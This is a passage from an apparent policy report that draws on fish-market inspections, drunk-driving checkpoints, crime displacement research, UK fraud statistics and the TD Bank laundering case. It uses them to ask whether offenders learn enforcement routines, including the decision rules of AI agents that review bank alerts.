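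After ten days and five visits, her estimate is 6/30, or 20%. But by now she has noticed that inspectors rarely look in the cooler at the back of the stall, and hiding the fish there works 60% of the time. A disguised sale brings 10 − 100 × 0.2 × 0.4 − 1 = 1, so she starts selling again.

Another vendor might see only three visits in the same ten days. She estimates a lower chance of a visit, 13%, but she has also learned less. If her best disguise works only 20% of the time, a disguised sale would lose about 1.7 on average, so she stays out of the trade. In this example, fewer inspections lead to less crime.

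That advantage is temporary because the model assumes that no disguise is ever perfect. Once both vendors have learned all they can, the one inspected more often has more reason to stop. In a 30-period simulation, frequent inspections do worse than rare ones only between about periods 12 and 24. The model is therefore consistent with frequent inspections doing either better or worse than rare ones, and it supports the weak Chilean result less than it seems to.

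The model also explains why predictable visits work badly. The vendor keeps a separate estimate for each market, so if inspectors visit only one of her two markets, she stops selling there and carries on in the other. But if the inspectors have too few visits to deter her in both, concentrating on one is better in the long run, as in the inspection game with too many channels to cover.

### Hidden fish and "frozen" fish

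The mystery shoppers found that vendors disguised illegal sales in two ways. Some kept their hake out of sight, often in a cooler behind their price board. Others put it on ice and claimed that it had been caught in August, before the ban. The law also forbade the sale of frozen hake in September, but inspectors fined vendors for it much less often.

The vendors' claim that the fish had been frozen was mostly untrue, as far as the researchers could tell. Many vendors admitted to the shoppers that the "frozen" fish was fresh, and stalls without a freezer were, if anything, more likely to offer it.

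During the inspection period, 7.2% of vendors in the circuits assigned to inspections sold "frozen" hake and 3.2% sold hidden hake. Neither disguise appeared in uninspected markets more than 10 kilometres from an inspected circuit. In uninspected markets within 10 kilometres, 4% of vendors used one of the two disguises, so some of them had probably heard about the inspections from others.

Disguised sales became more common during the month. By the last week, nearly 70% of the stalls still selling hake in the inspected circuits were hiding it or calling it frozen, and after a fourth visit almost all of them were. These percentages exaggerate the change, because open sellers were giving up, which raised the disguised share of those that remained. But the share of all stalls making disguised sales also grew. The researchers did not specify their tests of learning before seeing the data, so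 these results deserve less confidence than the comparison between schedules.

The apparent effect of the inspections depends on which sales are counted. In circuits with inspections but no information campaign, sales of fresh hake on open display fell by 18 points more than in the comparison circuits. When the researchers also counted hidden and "frozen" hake, the difference shrank to 13 points, which could be due to chance. Even 13 points may overstate the effect, because sales of hake in any form were about nine points more common in these circuits than in the comparison circuits before the inspections began. That gap may also be due to chance, but it means that part of the later fall could be a return to normal.

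Sernapesca's own figures would have looked even better, because its inspectors found illegal hake at 11% of the stalls they checked, about a third of the rate the shoppers found.

The information campaign reduced sales by the same 13 points on either count, because vendors have no reason to hide fish from customers who want to buy it. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak estimate that saving one hake cost $4.98 through the campaign, $4.51 through unpredictable inspections and $13.11 through predictable ones. The government chose to expand the campaign. It expected vendors to find more ways around the inspections, which Sernapesca would have had to keep revising.

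### Checkpoints in Rajasthan

In *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources*, Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2024) report an Indian experiment that tested a simpler kind of routine. They worked with the Rajasthan police on a campaign against drunk driving, with a pilot in 2010 and a larger round in 2011. Drivers had met almost no enforcement before. Even during the campaign, surveyors saw a checkpoint on only seven of the 925 nights they spent at police stations in the comparison group.

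Each local police chief ranked the three best places to catch drunk drivers. The researchers then randomly assigned stations to fixed checkpoints, rotating checkpoints or the comparison group. Stations with fixed checkpoints used the best place every time, on the same day or days of the week as far as possible. Stations with rotating checkpoints moved among all three places on random days. Across both rounds, 147 stations ran checkpoints and 76 did not. The checkpoints ran from seven to ten in the evening, one, two or three times a week. Police impounded a drunk driver's vehicle, and the driver usually had to pay a fine of about $50.

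Across all the stations that ran checkpoints, accidents at night fell by 17% and deaths at night by 25% over the campaign and the following 90 days. For rotating checkpoints alone, the paper's tables give larger falls of 35% in accidents and 36% in deaths. J-PAL's *Deterring Drunk Driving in India*, a summary from a research network that helped to run the experiment, gives slightly smaller figures of 29% and 30%. The paper's abstract wrongly attributes the 17% and 25% falls to rotating checkpoints, but its introduction attributes them correctly.

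The researchers could not distinguish the effect of fixed checkpoints from chance, but this does not show that fixed checkpoints had no effect. The tables imply that accidents fell by about 8% and deaths by about 22% at those stations, both with wide margins of error. Rotating checkpoints did better than fixed ones at preventing accidents (p = 0.013), but the difference in deaths was not statistically significant (p = 0.487).

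There are other reasons for caution. Police held only 63% of the scheduled checkpoints that surveyors visited. The accident records don't show whether anyone had been drinking. According to the AEA RCT Registry's *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (2017), the researchers registered the experiment in August 2017, years after it ended, so there is no public plan from before the results to compare the analysis with.

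The catches at the checkpoints give more direct evidence of learning. Each week, police at fixed checkpoints caught about 0.1 fewer drunk drivers a night than the week before, compared with an average of 1.3 a night across all checkpoints. At rotating checkpoints the number hardly changed. More frequent checks also reduced the catch per night at fixed checkpoints but not at rotating ones. The accident figures suggest that many drunk drivers had taken another road, though a police chief who looked only at the fixed checkpoint might have concluded that drunk driving was disappearing.

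However, drunk drivers don't seem to have switched to the second-best road. In the week after the campaign, police were supposed to hold one last check on that road in every area, including the comparison areas. Where checkpoints had rotated, they caught 63% fewer drunk drivers than in the comparison areas. Where checkpoints had stayed on the best road, they caught 32% fewer, even though police had not checked the second-best road there before. The 32% figure is imprecise and could be due to chance, but it doesn't suggest that large numbers of drivers had moved to that road.

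Drivers seem to have learned mainly from what they saw themselves. Banerjee and colleagues did not find the sharp drop in accidents in the few nights after a checkpoint that should have occurred if news of it had spread quickly. J-PAL reports that the effect disappeared over about 91 days after the last checkpoint.

### Drivers as gamblers

Banerjee and colleagues use a multi-armed bandit, a standard model of choice under uncertainty, to explain where the drivers went. The name comes from a gambler facing several slot machines ("one-armed bandits") who doesn't know how often each one pays. The gambler can learn about a machine only by playing it, and so must choose between playing the one that has done best so far and trying another.

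The Rajasthan model treats three roads as the machines. Each night, a person who might drink and drive picks one of them or stays at home. The model tracks the person's beliefs about whether a crackdown is on, how likely a checkpoint is on each road if it is, and how soon the crackdown will end. Meeting the police proves that the crackdown is on, but driving without meeting them is less conclusive, because the crackdown may have ended or the police may have been elsewhere.

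If π is the driver's belief that a crackdown is on, λ the chance of a checkpoint on his road during a crackdown and η the chance that the crackdown ends on a given night, then after a night without police his belief becomes

new π = (1 − η) × π(1 − λ) / (π(1 − λ) + 1 − π)

For example, suppose a driver is 75% sure that there is a crackdown and expects a checkpoint on his road half the time during one. If he drives and meets no police, his belief drops to 0.375/0.625, or 60%. If he also thinks there is a 20% chance that the crackdown ended that night, it drops to 48%. A driver who stays at home learns nothing about the roads, but he also grows less sure of the crackdown as time passes.

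The researchers then estimated which starting beliefs best fit the arrests and accidents. By these estimates, drivers initially put the chance of a checkpoint during a crackdown at about 15% a night on the best road for catching them, 12% on the second and 6% on the third. They thought a crackdown had about an even chance of ending within three nights. A single encounter was enough to shift their expectations for the first and third roads, but their expectations for the second changed slowly.

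This gives an explanation for the fixed checkpoints. Drivers who met the police on the first road also avoided the second, because they already thought it risky. They tried the third, met no police there and kept using it. But the published counts don't cover the third road in those areas, so this last step comes from the model, not from observation.

Banerjee and colleagues also used the model to look for the best way to spend 20 checkpoints over at most 120 days:

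| What drivers believe at the start | Police announce the campaign | Best length | Checkpoints on the first road | Fall in drunk driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As estimated in Rajasthan | No | 100 days | 40% | 67% |
| As estimated in Rajasthan | Yes | 105 days | 40% | 72% |
| The truth, from long experience | No | 20 days | 90% | 97% |
| The truth, from long experience | Yes | More than 22 days | Anything from 5% to 95% | 100% |

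In Rajasthan, drivers expected a crackdown to be short and the third road to be fairly safe. The best campaign is therefore long and spread out, so that drivers gradually learn that both expectations were wrong.

If drivers already know from experience how the police operate, the police don't have to teach them. The best unannounced campaign sets up one checkpoint a night for 20 days. It puts 18 of them on the first road, where most drunk drivers will quickly notice that the campaign has started. The other two go to the remaining roads, giving each a 5% chance of a checkpoint on any night, which in the model is enough to keep drivers from moving there. As in the inspection game, the police need to keep secret only where that night's checkpoint will be.

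Nobody has tried these policies on real drivers, and they depend on how much drivers fear the police. Drivers' estimated dislike of meeting a checkpoint is far greater than their pleasure in driving drunk, but the standard error is almost as large as the estimate itself. If police skip some checkpoints, as they did in the experiment, the best campaign lasts about 40 days instead of 20.

### From schedules to decision rules

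A fixed checkpoint operates at a predictable place and time, but an AI agent that reviews every alert has no schedule to learn. An offender would instead need to learn its decision rule, meaning which cases it closes. The Rajasthan experiment provides little evidence about whether offenders can do this, because once the police stopped a drunk driver, nothing he said could change the breathalyser result.

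Vendors' use of the word "frozen" for their hake is much closer to the problem with agents. They found a description that inspectors tended to accept, and more of them used it as the month went on. This resembles the launderer who writes "restaurant" on a form because the agent closes alerts about restaurants.

Still, the researchers randomised the inspection visits but not whether inspectors accepted the vendors' excuse. The comparison with uninspected markets is good evidence that inspections led vendors to disguise their fish. It doesn't show how vendors would have reacted if half the inspectors had stopped accepting the excuse, which is the experiment a bank would most like to see.

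There is other evidence that people exploit decision rules once they know them. Colombia used a poverty score to decide who could receive welfare benefits, and the local officials who ran the interviews eventually received the formula. Camacho and Conover found in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (2011) that the distribution of scores then developed a sharp break exactly at the cut-off for benefits. Because the officials were given the rule and didn't have to work it out, the case is a better guide to what happens when an agent's instructions leak than to whether outsiders could infer them.

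Fish vendors and drivers also got much clearer feedback than a money launderer does. Vendors saw what the inspector checked, and drivers could easily see a roadblock. The Chilean results are therefore more relevant to social networks and marketplaces, where offenders also see the outcome quickly, than to banks.

The vendors ran small stalls and weren't professional criminals, yet they found workable disguises within a month. A launderer has more money and time for learning, so with equally good feedback he would presumably do at least as well. But the simulated 20-day campaign works because even a 5% chance of meeting the police frightens drivers off the side roads. That chance may not much frighten a criminal who opens accounts in other people's names and expects to lose some of them, so a bank shouldn't take the campaign's 90% concentration as a guide to where to put its investigators.

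An agent's speed might matter as well. In Chile, the most inspected circuits received about five visits in a month, while a spammer facing an automated reviewer could get five answers in a few minutes. In the Chilean model, extra visits also make vendors more afraid of the next one. If an agent already reviews every post, answering faster doesn't make a review more likely, so it may only help offenders learn.

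That would be a disadvantage of instant decisions, but the argument extends the weaker of the two Chilean results (p = 0.28) to a very different setting. A platform could test it by delaying some decisions at random and checking whether spammers who wait longer need more attempts to get through.

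## When enforcement tightens, does crime stop or move?

Offenders who learn an enforcer's routine may give up, or they may carry on somewhere the enforcer isn't looking. The number of cases falls either way, so an enforcer who counts only cases can't tell which happened. When crime moves because enforcement has tightened, criminologists call it displacement. They have studied it for decades, mostly on streets, and have found less of it than many people expect, but there are reasons to expect more in financial crime.

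### How crime moves

*Analyzing Crime Displacement and Diffusion* (Guerette, 2009), a guide for US police, lists five things an offender can change: the place, the time, the target, the method and the offence. Take a criminal who shops online with stolen card details. If one shop improves its checks, he can try another, or order at night when fewer staff are on duty. He can switch to the customers of a different bank. He might persuade cardholders to send him money themselves, or give up on cards and steal parcels.

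Someone else may also take over his business after police arrest him. Guerette calls this replacement because no offender has changed what he does, but the shop loses the same amount of money.

When enforcement tightens in one place, crime sometimes also falls where enforcement did not change, instead of moving there. Criminologists call this diffusion of benefits. Burglars, for example, don't know exactly where the extra patrols end, so some avoid the neighbouring streets too.

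To find out whether crime has stopped or moved, researchers compare three areas. The response area gets the extra enforcement. The buffer zone is next to it, where crime would most likely move. The control zone is similar to the response area but unaffected by the enforcement, so researchers can use it to estimate what would have happened anyway.

Guerette illustrates the sum with invented figures for one response area and two buffer zones. Crime falls by 100 in the response area, rises by 50 in one buffer zone and falls by 25 in the other, for a net fall of 75. That sum leaves out the control zone. Suppose crime there fell by 10% over the same period, perhaps because of bad weather. Without the extra enforcement, we would then expect a 10% fall in the other areas as well:

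| Area | Crimes before | Crimes after | Simple change | Expected after a 10% fall | Change due to enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response area | 200 | 100 | −100 | 180 | −80 |
| First buffer zone | 100 | 150 | +50 | 90 | +60 |
| Second buffer zone | 75 | 50 | −25 | 67.5 | −17.5 |
| Total | 375 | 300 | −75 | 337.5 | −37.5 |

The weather accounted for half of the apparent benefit. The size of the buffer zone also affects whether a study detects crime that has moved. Fifty extra crimes are obvious in a zone that normally has 100, but not in one that normally has 10,000. But a zone that is too small misses the offenders who went further away.

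### What happened on the streets

For a review published in 2009, Guerette and the criminologist Kate Bowers looked at 102 evaluations of measures that make a particular crime harder to commit, such as better locks or closed streets. Many evaluations checked for more than one kind of displacement. Guerette's guide gives the results for 572 such checks:

| What might have changed | Checks | Displacement found | Diffusion of benefits found |
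|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Offence | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |
| All | 572 | 26% | 27% |

The bottom row shows the well-known result that displacement turns up in about a quarter of checks and diffusion about as often. Diffusion matches displacement only because of the checks on place. Across the other 300 checks, displacement appeared in 28% and diffusion in 17%. Researchers looked for a change of method in only 49 checks, which limits the evidence relevant to launderers, who can often carry on just by changing their method.

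These percentages also count every finding equally, whatever its size. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, two reviewers recorded whether each result was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion. Crime in any neighbourhood rises and falls, so some results would fit each description even if no offender had reacted. In the 13 evaluations where sizes were available, when crime did move to other places, less of it moved than the measure had prevented.

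Later reviews concentrate on hot-spot policing, in which police spend extra time at the few places with the most crime. The College of Policing's *Hot spots policing* (2018), a summary for British police last updated in September 2026, draws on two of these reviews. The larger, from 2019, covered 65 studies and found a small diffusion of benefits overall, with statistically significant displacement in only one study. The other, from 2024, covered 32 studies of violence and found that violent crime fell by 24% at the hot spots compared with control locations, with no overall sign of displacement or diffusion nearby.

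Two older analyses reissued in 2026 support this view. *Does Hot Spots Policing Have Meaningful Impacts on Crime?* (2026) argues that the usual statistic understates the benefits of hot-spot policing, and estimates that it reduces crime by 16% on average. *Does Crime Just Move Around the Corner?* (2026), a controlled study of displacement, concludes that the benefits most likely spread to nearby areas.

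*Is Crime Displacement Inevitable?* (2025), a study of police crackdowns in the Brazilian city of Fortaleza, points out that only some hot-spot studies tried to measure what happened to crime nearby. Those that did were often small, with a median of fewer than 30 hot spots in each group, and some looked only one or two blocks away.

### The Bogotá experiment

Bogotá tried the same thing on a far larger scale in 2016. Blattman, Green and colleagues worked with the city on 1,919 street segments, each running from one intersection to the next (*Place-based interventions at scale*, 2019). They randomly chose 756 segments for extra policing and 201 for better municipal services, such as street lighting and rubbish collection, with 75 getting both. For eight months, police spent about 169 minutes a day on each segment chosen for extra policing, compared with 92 on each of the others in the experiment.

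The researchers estimate that all this prevented about 101 crimes on the treated streets and added about 914 on streets within 250 metres, a net increase of 813 crimes, or 2% of the city's total. The 95% confidence interval runs from 914 fewer crimes to 1,926 more, so the experiment doesn't show that crime went up, but it does make a large fall very unlikely. *Place-Based Interventions at Scale* (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2021), the published version, rules out a total reduction of more than 2%.

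Nearly all of the apparent displacement comes from a tiny effect on streets near the extra patrols. These streets averaged 0.017 more crimes each over the eight months, or about one more for every 60 streets. If patrols moved no crime, the chance of seeing an effect this large would be about 11%. Across 52,095 such streets, the effect adds up to roughly 870 crimes. In an experiment with 30 hot spots and 20 streets around each, it would have produced about ten extra crimes, too few to notice. The older studies may therefore have missed real displacement, although Blattman and colleagues can't prove that they did.

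They also estimated that property crime rose by about 990 crimes in total, while violent crime fell by about 177. Neither change is statistically significant alone, and the gap between them is significant only by a lenient standard (p = 0.071). J-PAL's *Improving Security through Concentrated Policing in Bogotá, Colombia* advises caution about the fall in violent crime, and the abstract of the published version mentions only the movement of property crime.

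Still, the pattern makes sense. A man whom the police keep from a fight on Friday has no need to find another on Saturday, but a phone thief who goes home empty-handed still wants the money. Blattman and colleagues point to research from Mexico in which drug trafficking moved to nearby municipalities when enforcement increased. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement*, which is otherwise quite dismissive of displacement, also says that offenders who want money are more likely to look for another target than those who act out of emotion. Money launderers are motivated almost entirely by money.

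### From copied cards to remote purchases

Card fraud is the standard example of financial crime that moved. The magnetic stripe on a bank card holds the same data for every payment, so a criminal who copies it can make a working duplicate. A chip produces a new code for each payment, so copying the data from an old payment isn't enough. Britain introduced chip cards with PINs in the mid-2000s, and the United States switched to chip cards about ten years later.

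The chip made copied cards much less useful in shops, but it does nothing when someone types a card number into a website. Remote purchases are now the main form of card fraud. Business Quarter's *UK card fraud losses rise to £594.9m* (2026), which uses data from the trade body UK Finance, gives these losses on UK-issued cards:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Remote purchases | £412.5m | £423.5m |
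| Identity fraud | £61.5m | £54m |
| All card fraud | £592.5m | £594.9m |

Remote purchases made up 71% of the 2025 total. That is consistent with the chip driving criminals online but doesn't prove it, because honest shoppers moved online in the same years and gave criminals more to steal there. A proper test would need a control zone, such as a country where shopping moved online while cards kept their magnetic stripes.

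Total card losses have fallen slightly from £620.6m in 2019, even before adjusting for inflation. If criminals had made up elsewhere for everything they lost to card security, we might expect the total to have grown along with online shopping. But some of the crime may have moved away from cards, which figures for card losses can't show.

Banks then tried to stop remote purchase fraud with one-time passcodes, which a customer receives by phone and types in to confirm a payment. According to the consumer organisation Which?, these and similar checks deterred card fraudsters only briefly. MoneyAge's *Over £1.1bn stolen through fraud in 2024* reports that cases of remote purchase fraud rose by 22% in 2024 after falling for several years. They rose another 13% in 2025, to a record 3.2 million. Verafin's *Fraud remains a national security threat as criminals steal almost £1.3 billion* describes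 one way around the passcodes, in which criminals obtained a customer's code and used it to make payments or to set up a digital wallet with the customer's card.

### The latest British figures

If criminals can get a passcode by fooling the customer, they may do better to have the customer make the whole payment. UK Finance calls this authorised fraud, because the victim sends the money, for example to a fake investment firm. In unauthorised fraud, the criminal takes the money without the victim's consent. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) gives the newest totals:

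| Type of fraud | Losses, first half of 2026 | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised | £343.5m | −2% |
| Authorised | £316m | +22% |
| Total | £659.5m | +8% |

Payment Expert's *UK Finance* (2026) had already described fraudsters as moving away from technical attacks and towards manipulating people. The losses in the table changed in the directions that shift would suggest, but by very different amounts. Unauthorised losses fell by about £7m, while authorised losses rose by about £57m. Even if the entire fall was displaced into authorised fraud, it would explain only about an eighth of the rise. Displacement could explain more if unauthorised fraud would otherwise have grown, but we have no control zone from which to estimate that growth.

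Offenders could also adapt by stealing smaller amounts. Unauthorised losses fell by 5% in 2025 while the number of cases rose by 11%, so the average case shrank by about 14%. Which? suggests that fraudsters may have chosen smaller payments to stay below the level at which banks react, just as someone might deposit $9,500 to avoid a $10,000 report. This is a reasonable guess, but in the first half of 2026 cases fell by 17% and losses by only 2%, so the average case grew by about 18%. Either fraudsters stopped choosing smaller payments or the earlier fall had another cause.

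It could easily be something else, such as a different mix of victims or crimes. A case also isn't the same as a victim, because UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) counts each defrauded card or account separately. National totals like these can suggest that offenders have adapted, but they give little evidence of which defence offenders were adapting to.

### What moving costs a launderer

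Street offenders mostly stay close to places they know. Finding new targets takes effort, and a stranger doesn't know the escape routes or who else works the area. In some illegal markets, established dealers chase newcomers away.

Almost none of this protects a bank. A launderer can apply from home to a bank 500 miles away, and he doesn't have to fight rivals to open an account. He can also easily replace one bank with another, because nearly any current account can receive money and send it on, while a street corner with regular drug customers is hard to replace. And offenders can trade information over any distance, whereas Chile's fish vendors seem to have learned disguises only from markets within ten kilometres.

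It is also much harder to detect launderers moving from one bank to another. A bank has no surrounding streets to serve as a buffer zone. If 300 launderers left one bank and spread evenly over 600 others, each of those banks would gain half a launderer on average. As in Bogotá, an effect too small to see at any one place may still be large in total.

To find out whether suspect money had moved from a strictly supervised bank to a loosely supervised one, a researcher would need transaction records from both, before and after the stricter supervision began. Deposit totals wouldn't be enough, since honest customers also leave banks that keep asking them questions. Counting SARs wouldn't be enough either. A loosely supervised bank may not be looking for suspect money, so it could receive much more of it without filing more reports.

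However, moving still has drawbacks for the launderer. He needs an identity that will pass the new bank's checks, and his new account has none of the history that made the old one look normal. He also doesn't know the new bank's habits. As a rough example, suppose he loses 30 if he is caught, as in the inspection game, and the chance of being caught each month is 10% at the strict bank and 5% at the lax one. Moving then saves him an average of 1.5 a month. If the move costs 6, he breaks even after four months. If he also has to stop work for a month that would have brought in 10, breaking even takes nearly eleven.

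A launderer with a long-running business will therefore move, while one who has a single sum to clean may risk getting caught or give up. The lost month also matters. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing points out that even determined offenders need time to find new places or learn new methods, and commit less crime while they do.

It also has an encouraging example from banking. New identification procedures greatly reduced cheque fraud in Sweden, and researchers found no sign that the fraudsters had switched to other crimes they might plausibly have chosen. But the Center admits that offenders sometimes move where researchers can't track them, such as to other jurisdictions or internet fraud. Cheque fraudsters might move to either.

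If the strict bank and the lax bank buy the same AI agent and use the same settings, the launderer gains little by switching banks. But a disguise that works at one would also work at the other, so shared agents may reduce displacement between banks while increasing the reward for changing methods.

### Three reasons for a fall in alerts

The imaginary bank in the first section had 20,880 alerts a month, of which 900 concerned launderers. Suppose it brings in a tougher AI agent and closes more accounts as a result. Some months later, it has 300 fewer alerts about launderers, although its monitoring rules and its honest customers are the same as before. There are three things those launderers could have done:

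| What 300 launderers did | Alerts at this bank | Laundering at this bank | Laundering at other banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave up | 300 fewer | Falls | No change |
| Moved to other banks | 300 fewer | Falls | Rises |
| Learned to avoid alerts | 300 fewer | No change | No change |

The alert count is the same in every row. If 100 of the original 900 launderers did what each row describes, and all 900 handled similar sums, alerts about them would fall by a third. The money they launder through this bank would fall by only 22%, and the total they launder anywhere by only 11%.

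The bank wouldn't clearly see even the drop of a third, because it doesn't know which alerts are about launderers. Its total would fall by only 1.4%, from 20,880 to 20,580, which could happen in any quiet month. If every launderer disappeared, the total would still fall by only 4.3%. So when a bank announces that alerts are down by 20%, most of the missing alerts must have been about innocent people, which may be a real improvement but has very little to do with crime.

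Escalations are a better figure to watch, since the agent has already removed most of the false alarms. But they can also fall for any of the three reasons. And a launderer whose disguise works on the agent doesn't need to avoid alerts. He keeps triggering them at the usual rate, and the agent closes them.

If launderers leave for a competitor, the bank no longer has a problem and has no particular reason to ask where they went. A regulator who can compare several banks has more reason to care and is better placed to find out. If launderers stay and adapt, the bank is still legally responsible for catching them, as TD Bank learned after leaving its monitoring rules largely unchanged for years.

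A bank can get some idea of whether launderers have given up, left or adapted by following the customers behind its old alerts. If their accounts have closed or gone quiet, they have probably given up or left. If similar sums still pass through the accounts in a new pattern that no longer raises alerts, they have probably adapted. But this works only for launderers who keep their accounts, and the more professional ones may have come back under new names.

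## What happened when bank monitoring rules stood still?

A fixed monitoring rule is the simplest kind of consistent screener because it treats every matching case the same way until someone changes it. TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, left its rules almost unchanged for about eight years. The official record from its guilty plea in October 2024 describes in unusual detail what criminals did during that time.

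Much of that record is in *United States of America v. TD Bank US Holding Company* (2024), the Justice Department's charges against the bank's US parent company. More is in the *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) from the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). The bank admitted only the facts in its plea agreements, so FinCEN's other findings are the regulator's own account.

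### Eight years without a new rule

According to the Justice Department, TD Bank added no monitoring rules from 2014 until late 2022 and made no substantive changes to its existing ones, though it removed at least nine. FinCEN mentions a dozen additions between 2013 and 2015, so the standstill may have begun slightly later. A bank can test a rule by checking for suspicious activity just below the rule's threshold. From 2018 to 2022, TD Bank tested only one of its roughly 40 rules.

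TD's monitoring system did not check domestic ACH transfers, transfers between TD accounts or most cheques. Between January 2018 and April 2024, it left out 92% of transactions, worth $18.3 trillion, or 74% of the total value. That sum includes ordinary wages and bills, and nobody knows how much of it was criminal.

Some rules covered a product without effectively monitoring it. In 2017 the bank introduced Zelle, a service for sending money by phone. It later applied two existing rules to Zelle payments. These rules raised an alert if a customer received more than $10,000 or sent more than $9,000 within five days. But the bank limited personal Zelle payments to $10,000 in 30 days, so almost no activity could trigger the rules. Executives still told an examiner that the bank was monitoring Zelle.

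The bank left its rules unchanged mainly because of cost. Senior executives expected every department to keep its budget flat, and the bank spent less on US anti-money-laundering work in 2021 than in 2018, while profits rose by about 26%. Better rules would also have created more work. According to FinCEN, adding every high-risk country to the rules on cash machine withdrawals would have increased monthly alerts by more than 250%. When managers reviewed the rules on high-risk countries, they approved only changes that would not increase false alarms.

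### Gaps, weak resistance and bribes

The Justice Department describes three networks that used the bank, each with a different mix of advantages:

| Network | Moved through TD Bank | Gap in the rules | Other weak controls | Help from staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Da Ying Sze and associates | $474m, 2018–2021 | No rule for large cash deposits by businesses | Sze could deposit cash into other people's accounts | Accepted over $57,000 in gift cards |
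| Companies claiming to sell jewellery | $123m, 2021–2023 | The same gap, and no monitoring of transfers between TD accounts | No SAR until law enforcement contacted the bank | None alleged |
| Group withdrawing cash in Colombia | $39m, 2019–2022 | No rule for accounts with many debit cards | Some branches accepted photocopied passports | Opened accounts for bribes |

These amounts add up to $636 million, although the Justice Department puts the total at $671 million or more.

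The clearest gap was the lack of rules for large cash deposits by businesses, which TD Bank switched off in 2011 to recalibrate and didn't switch back on until late 2022. The jewellery companies deposited more than $122 million in cash in their main account without triggering an automated alert. The rules would have raised about 161 alerts on that account and 271 on accounts that Sze controlled.

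More alerts might not have stopped Sze, though, because plenty of people at the bank already suspected him. When one branch employee asked how his transactions could not be money laundering, a colleague in the back office replied, "oh it 100% is." Branches reported him to the compliance department, which was short of staff and told several of them to stop sending reports about customers it already knew about. Some employees took this to mean that the bank accepted the risk. After deciding to close a suspicious account, the bank took nearly four months on average to do it. Accounts linked to Sze and the Colombian group handled another $168 million after the bank decided to close them.

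Offenders overcame much of the remaining resistance by bribing bank employees. Sze said he gave employees gift cards to keep processing his transactions. Five employees opened accounts for people moving money to Colombia, for between $50 and $2,500 an account. They also replaced blocked cards and helped to lift freezes. Offenders with that kind of help have little need to learn how a bank's controls work.

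TD Bank and its parent agreed to pay $1.8 billion in the criminal case. TD Bank was the first national bank to plead guilty to conspiring to launder money, according to the Justice Department's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A.* FinCEN imposed a $1.3 billion penalty. The OCC (2024), which supervises national banks, imposed a $450 million penalty and restricted the bank's growth.

### What the launderers had learned

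Sze had tried many financial institutions and found that TD Bank had by far the most permissive policies. He put nearly three quarters of his money through it. The Colombian group made about 70% of its withdrawals by value from TD accounts, which had lower fees on foreign withdrawals, weak identity checks and plenty of cards.

There is also some evidence that stricter banks pushed offenders towards TD Bank. At a meeting in September 2019, TD's compliance managers said that safeguards at other banks were shutting out people who withdrew laundered money in Colombia, and that these people were turning to TD instead. Withdrawals in Colombia from TD accounts rose from $28.6 million in 2018 to $151.8 million in 2021. FinCEN describes what appears to be the same group of jewellery companies and says another bank had closed the group's accounts within a month, at about the time the group started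 using TD. This is more direct evidence of displacement than national fraud totals, although the managers' view was partly an inference.

These offenders had therefore learned which bank did the least to stop them. The record contains much less evidence that they had learned how its rules worked. Sze sometimes deposited more than $1 million in cash in a day, which suggests he was not trying to stay below a threshold. He set off some alerts, and the bank eventually filed SARs about his network, though they did not name him. The jewellery companies benefited from the lack of monitoring on transfers between TD accounts, but they may not have known about it. In 2021 a compliance technologist at the bank asked a colleague what "the bad guys" thought of its controls. "Easy target," the colleague replied, and mentioned the old rules. This exchange shows what staff believed, but the launderers may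 have chosen the bank for other reasons.

The launderers didn't need to understand the monitoring rules to end up at a bank where the rules were weak. If one bank closes a launderer's account after a month and another leaves it open for two years, most of his money will pass through the second bank, whatever he knows about its software. The TD Bank case is therefore strong evidence that unchanged controls attract and keep offenders, but only weak evidence that offenders work out the details of those controls.

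### A threshold that everyone knows

The $10,000 threshold for reporting cash is public, so nobody has to probe a bank to find it. The Treasury set it in 1972, according to *Novedades y Servicios, Inc. v. FinCEN* (2026), a decision on the reporting rules by the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court. If splitting deposits were legal, a launderer could lawfully avoid a report by keeping each deposit below the threshold. Lowering the threshold would not stop him, because he could make smaller deposits, and it would require banks to report many more honest customers.

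In 1986, Congress instead made it a crime to split a transaction in order to avoid the report, even if the money is clean. But a shopkeeper who deposits $9,500 because that is what she took in that week has done nothing wrong. Banks must also treat transactions designed to avoid the report as suspicious, so trying to avoid it can lead the bank to file a suspicious activity report.

A known threshold can even help the bank, because customers who try to stay below it leave a pattern. Suppose one customer in 1,000 launders money, and 20% of launderers but only 0.1% of honest customers make three deposits between $9,000 and $10,000 in a week. By the formula in the first section, about one in six customers who show this pattern is a launderer, compared with one in 23 for the imaginary bank's ordinary alerts. If the threshold were secret, launderers would have no special reason to deposit sums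 just below it, so the pattern would be about equally common in both groups and would not help the bank identify launderers.

A launderer can make the pattern harder to spot with smaller or more irregular deposits, but this takes more time and more visits. Sze's $474 million would have required over 47,000 deposits of less than $10,000 each. He made larger deposits instead, and the bank filed the cash reports required above $10,000. But it left his name off 564 of them, which covered $413 million, or an average of about $730,000 each. Branch staff usually listed the account holder as the person making the deposit, even when Sze was at the counter, so investigators got the wrong name.

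The usual argument for raising the threshold is inflation, since $10,000 bought far more in 1972. A threshold of $30,000 would spare many honest customers a report, but it would also let a launderer deposit three times as much at once without one. A string of $9,500 deposits would become much weaker evidence that someone was avoiding a report. Banks could instead look for clusters just under $30,000, which might stand out more because fewer honest customers deposit that much cash.

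### The orders along the Mexican border

In 1988, Congress allowed the Treasury to require reports on smaller transactions in chosen areas, because launderers were keeping their transactions below $10,000. These geographic targeting orders last up to 180 days unless the Treasury renews them. In 1989, the Treasury planned to keep them secret, explaining that otherwise "criminals merely will move on to another non-targeted branch."

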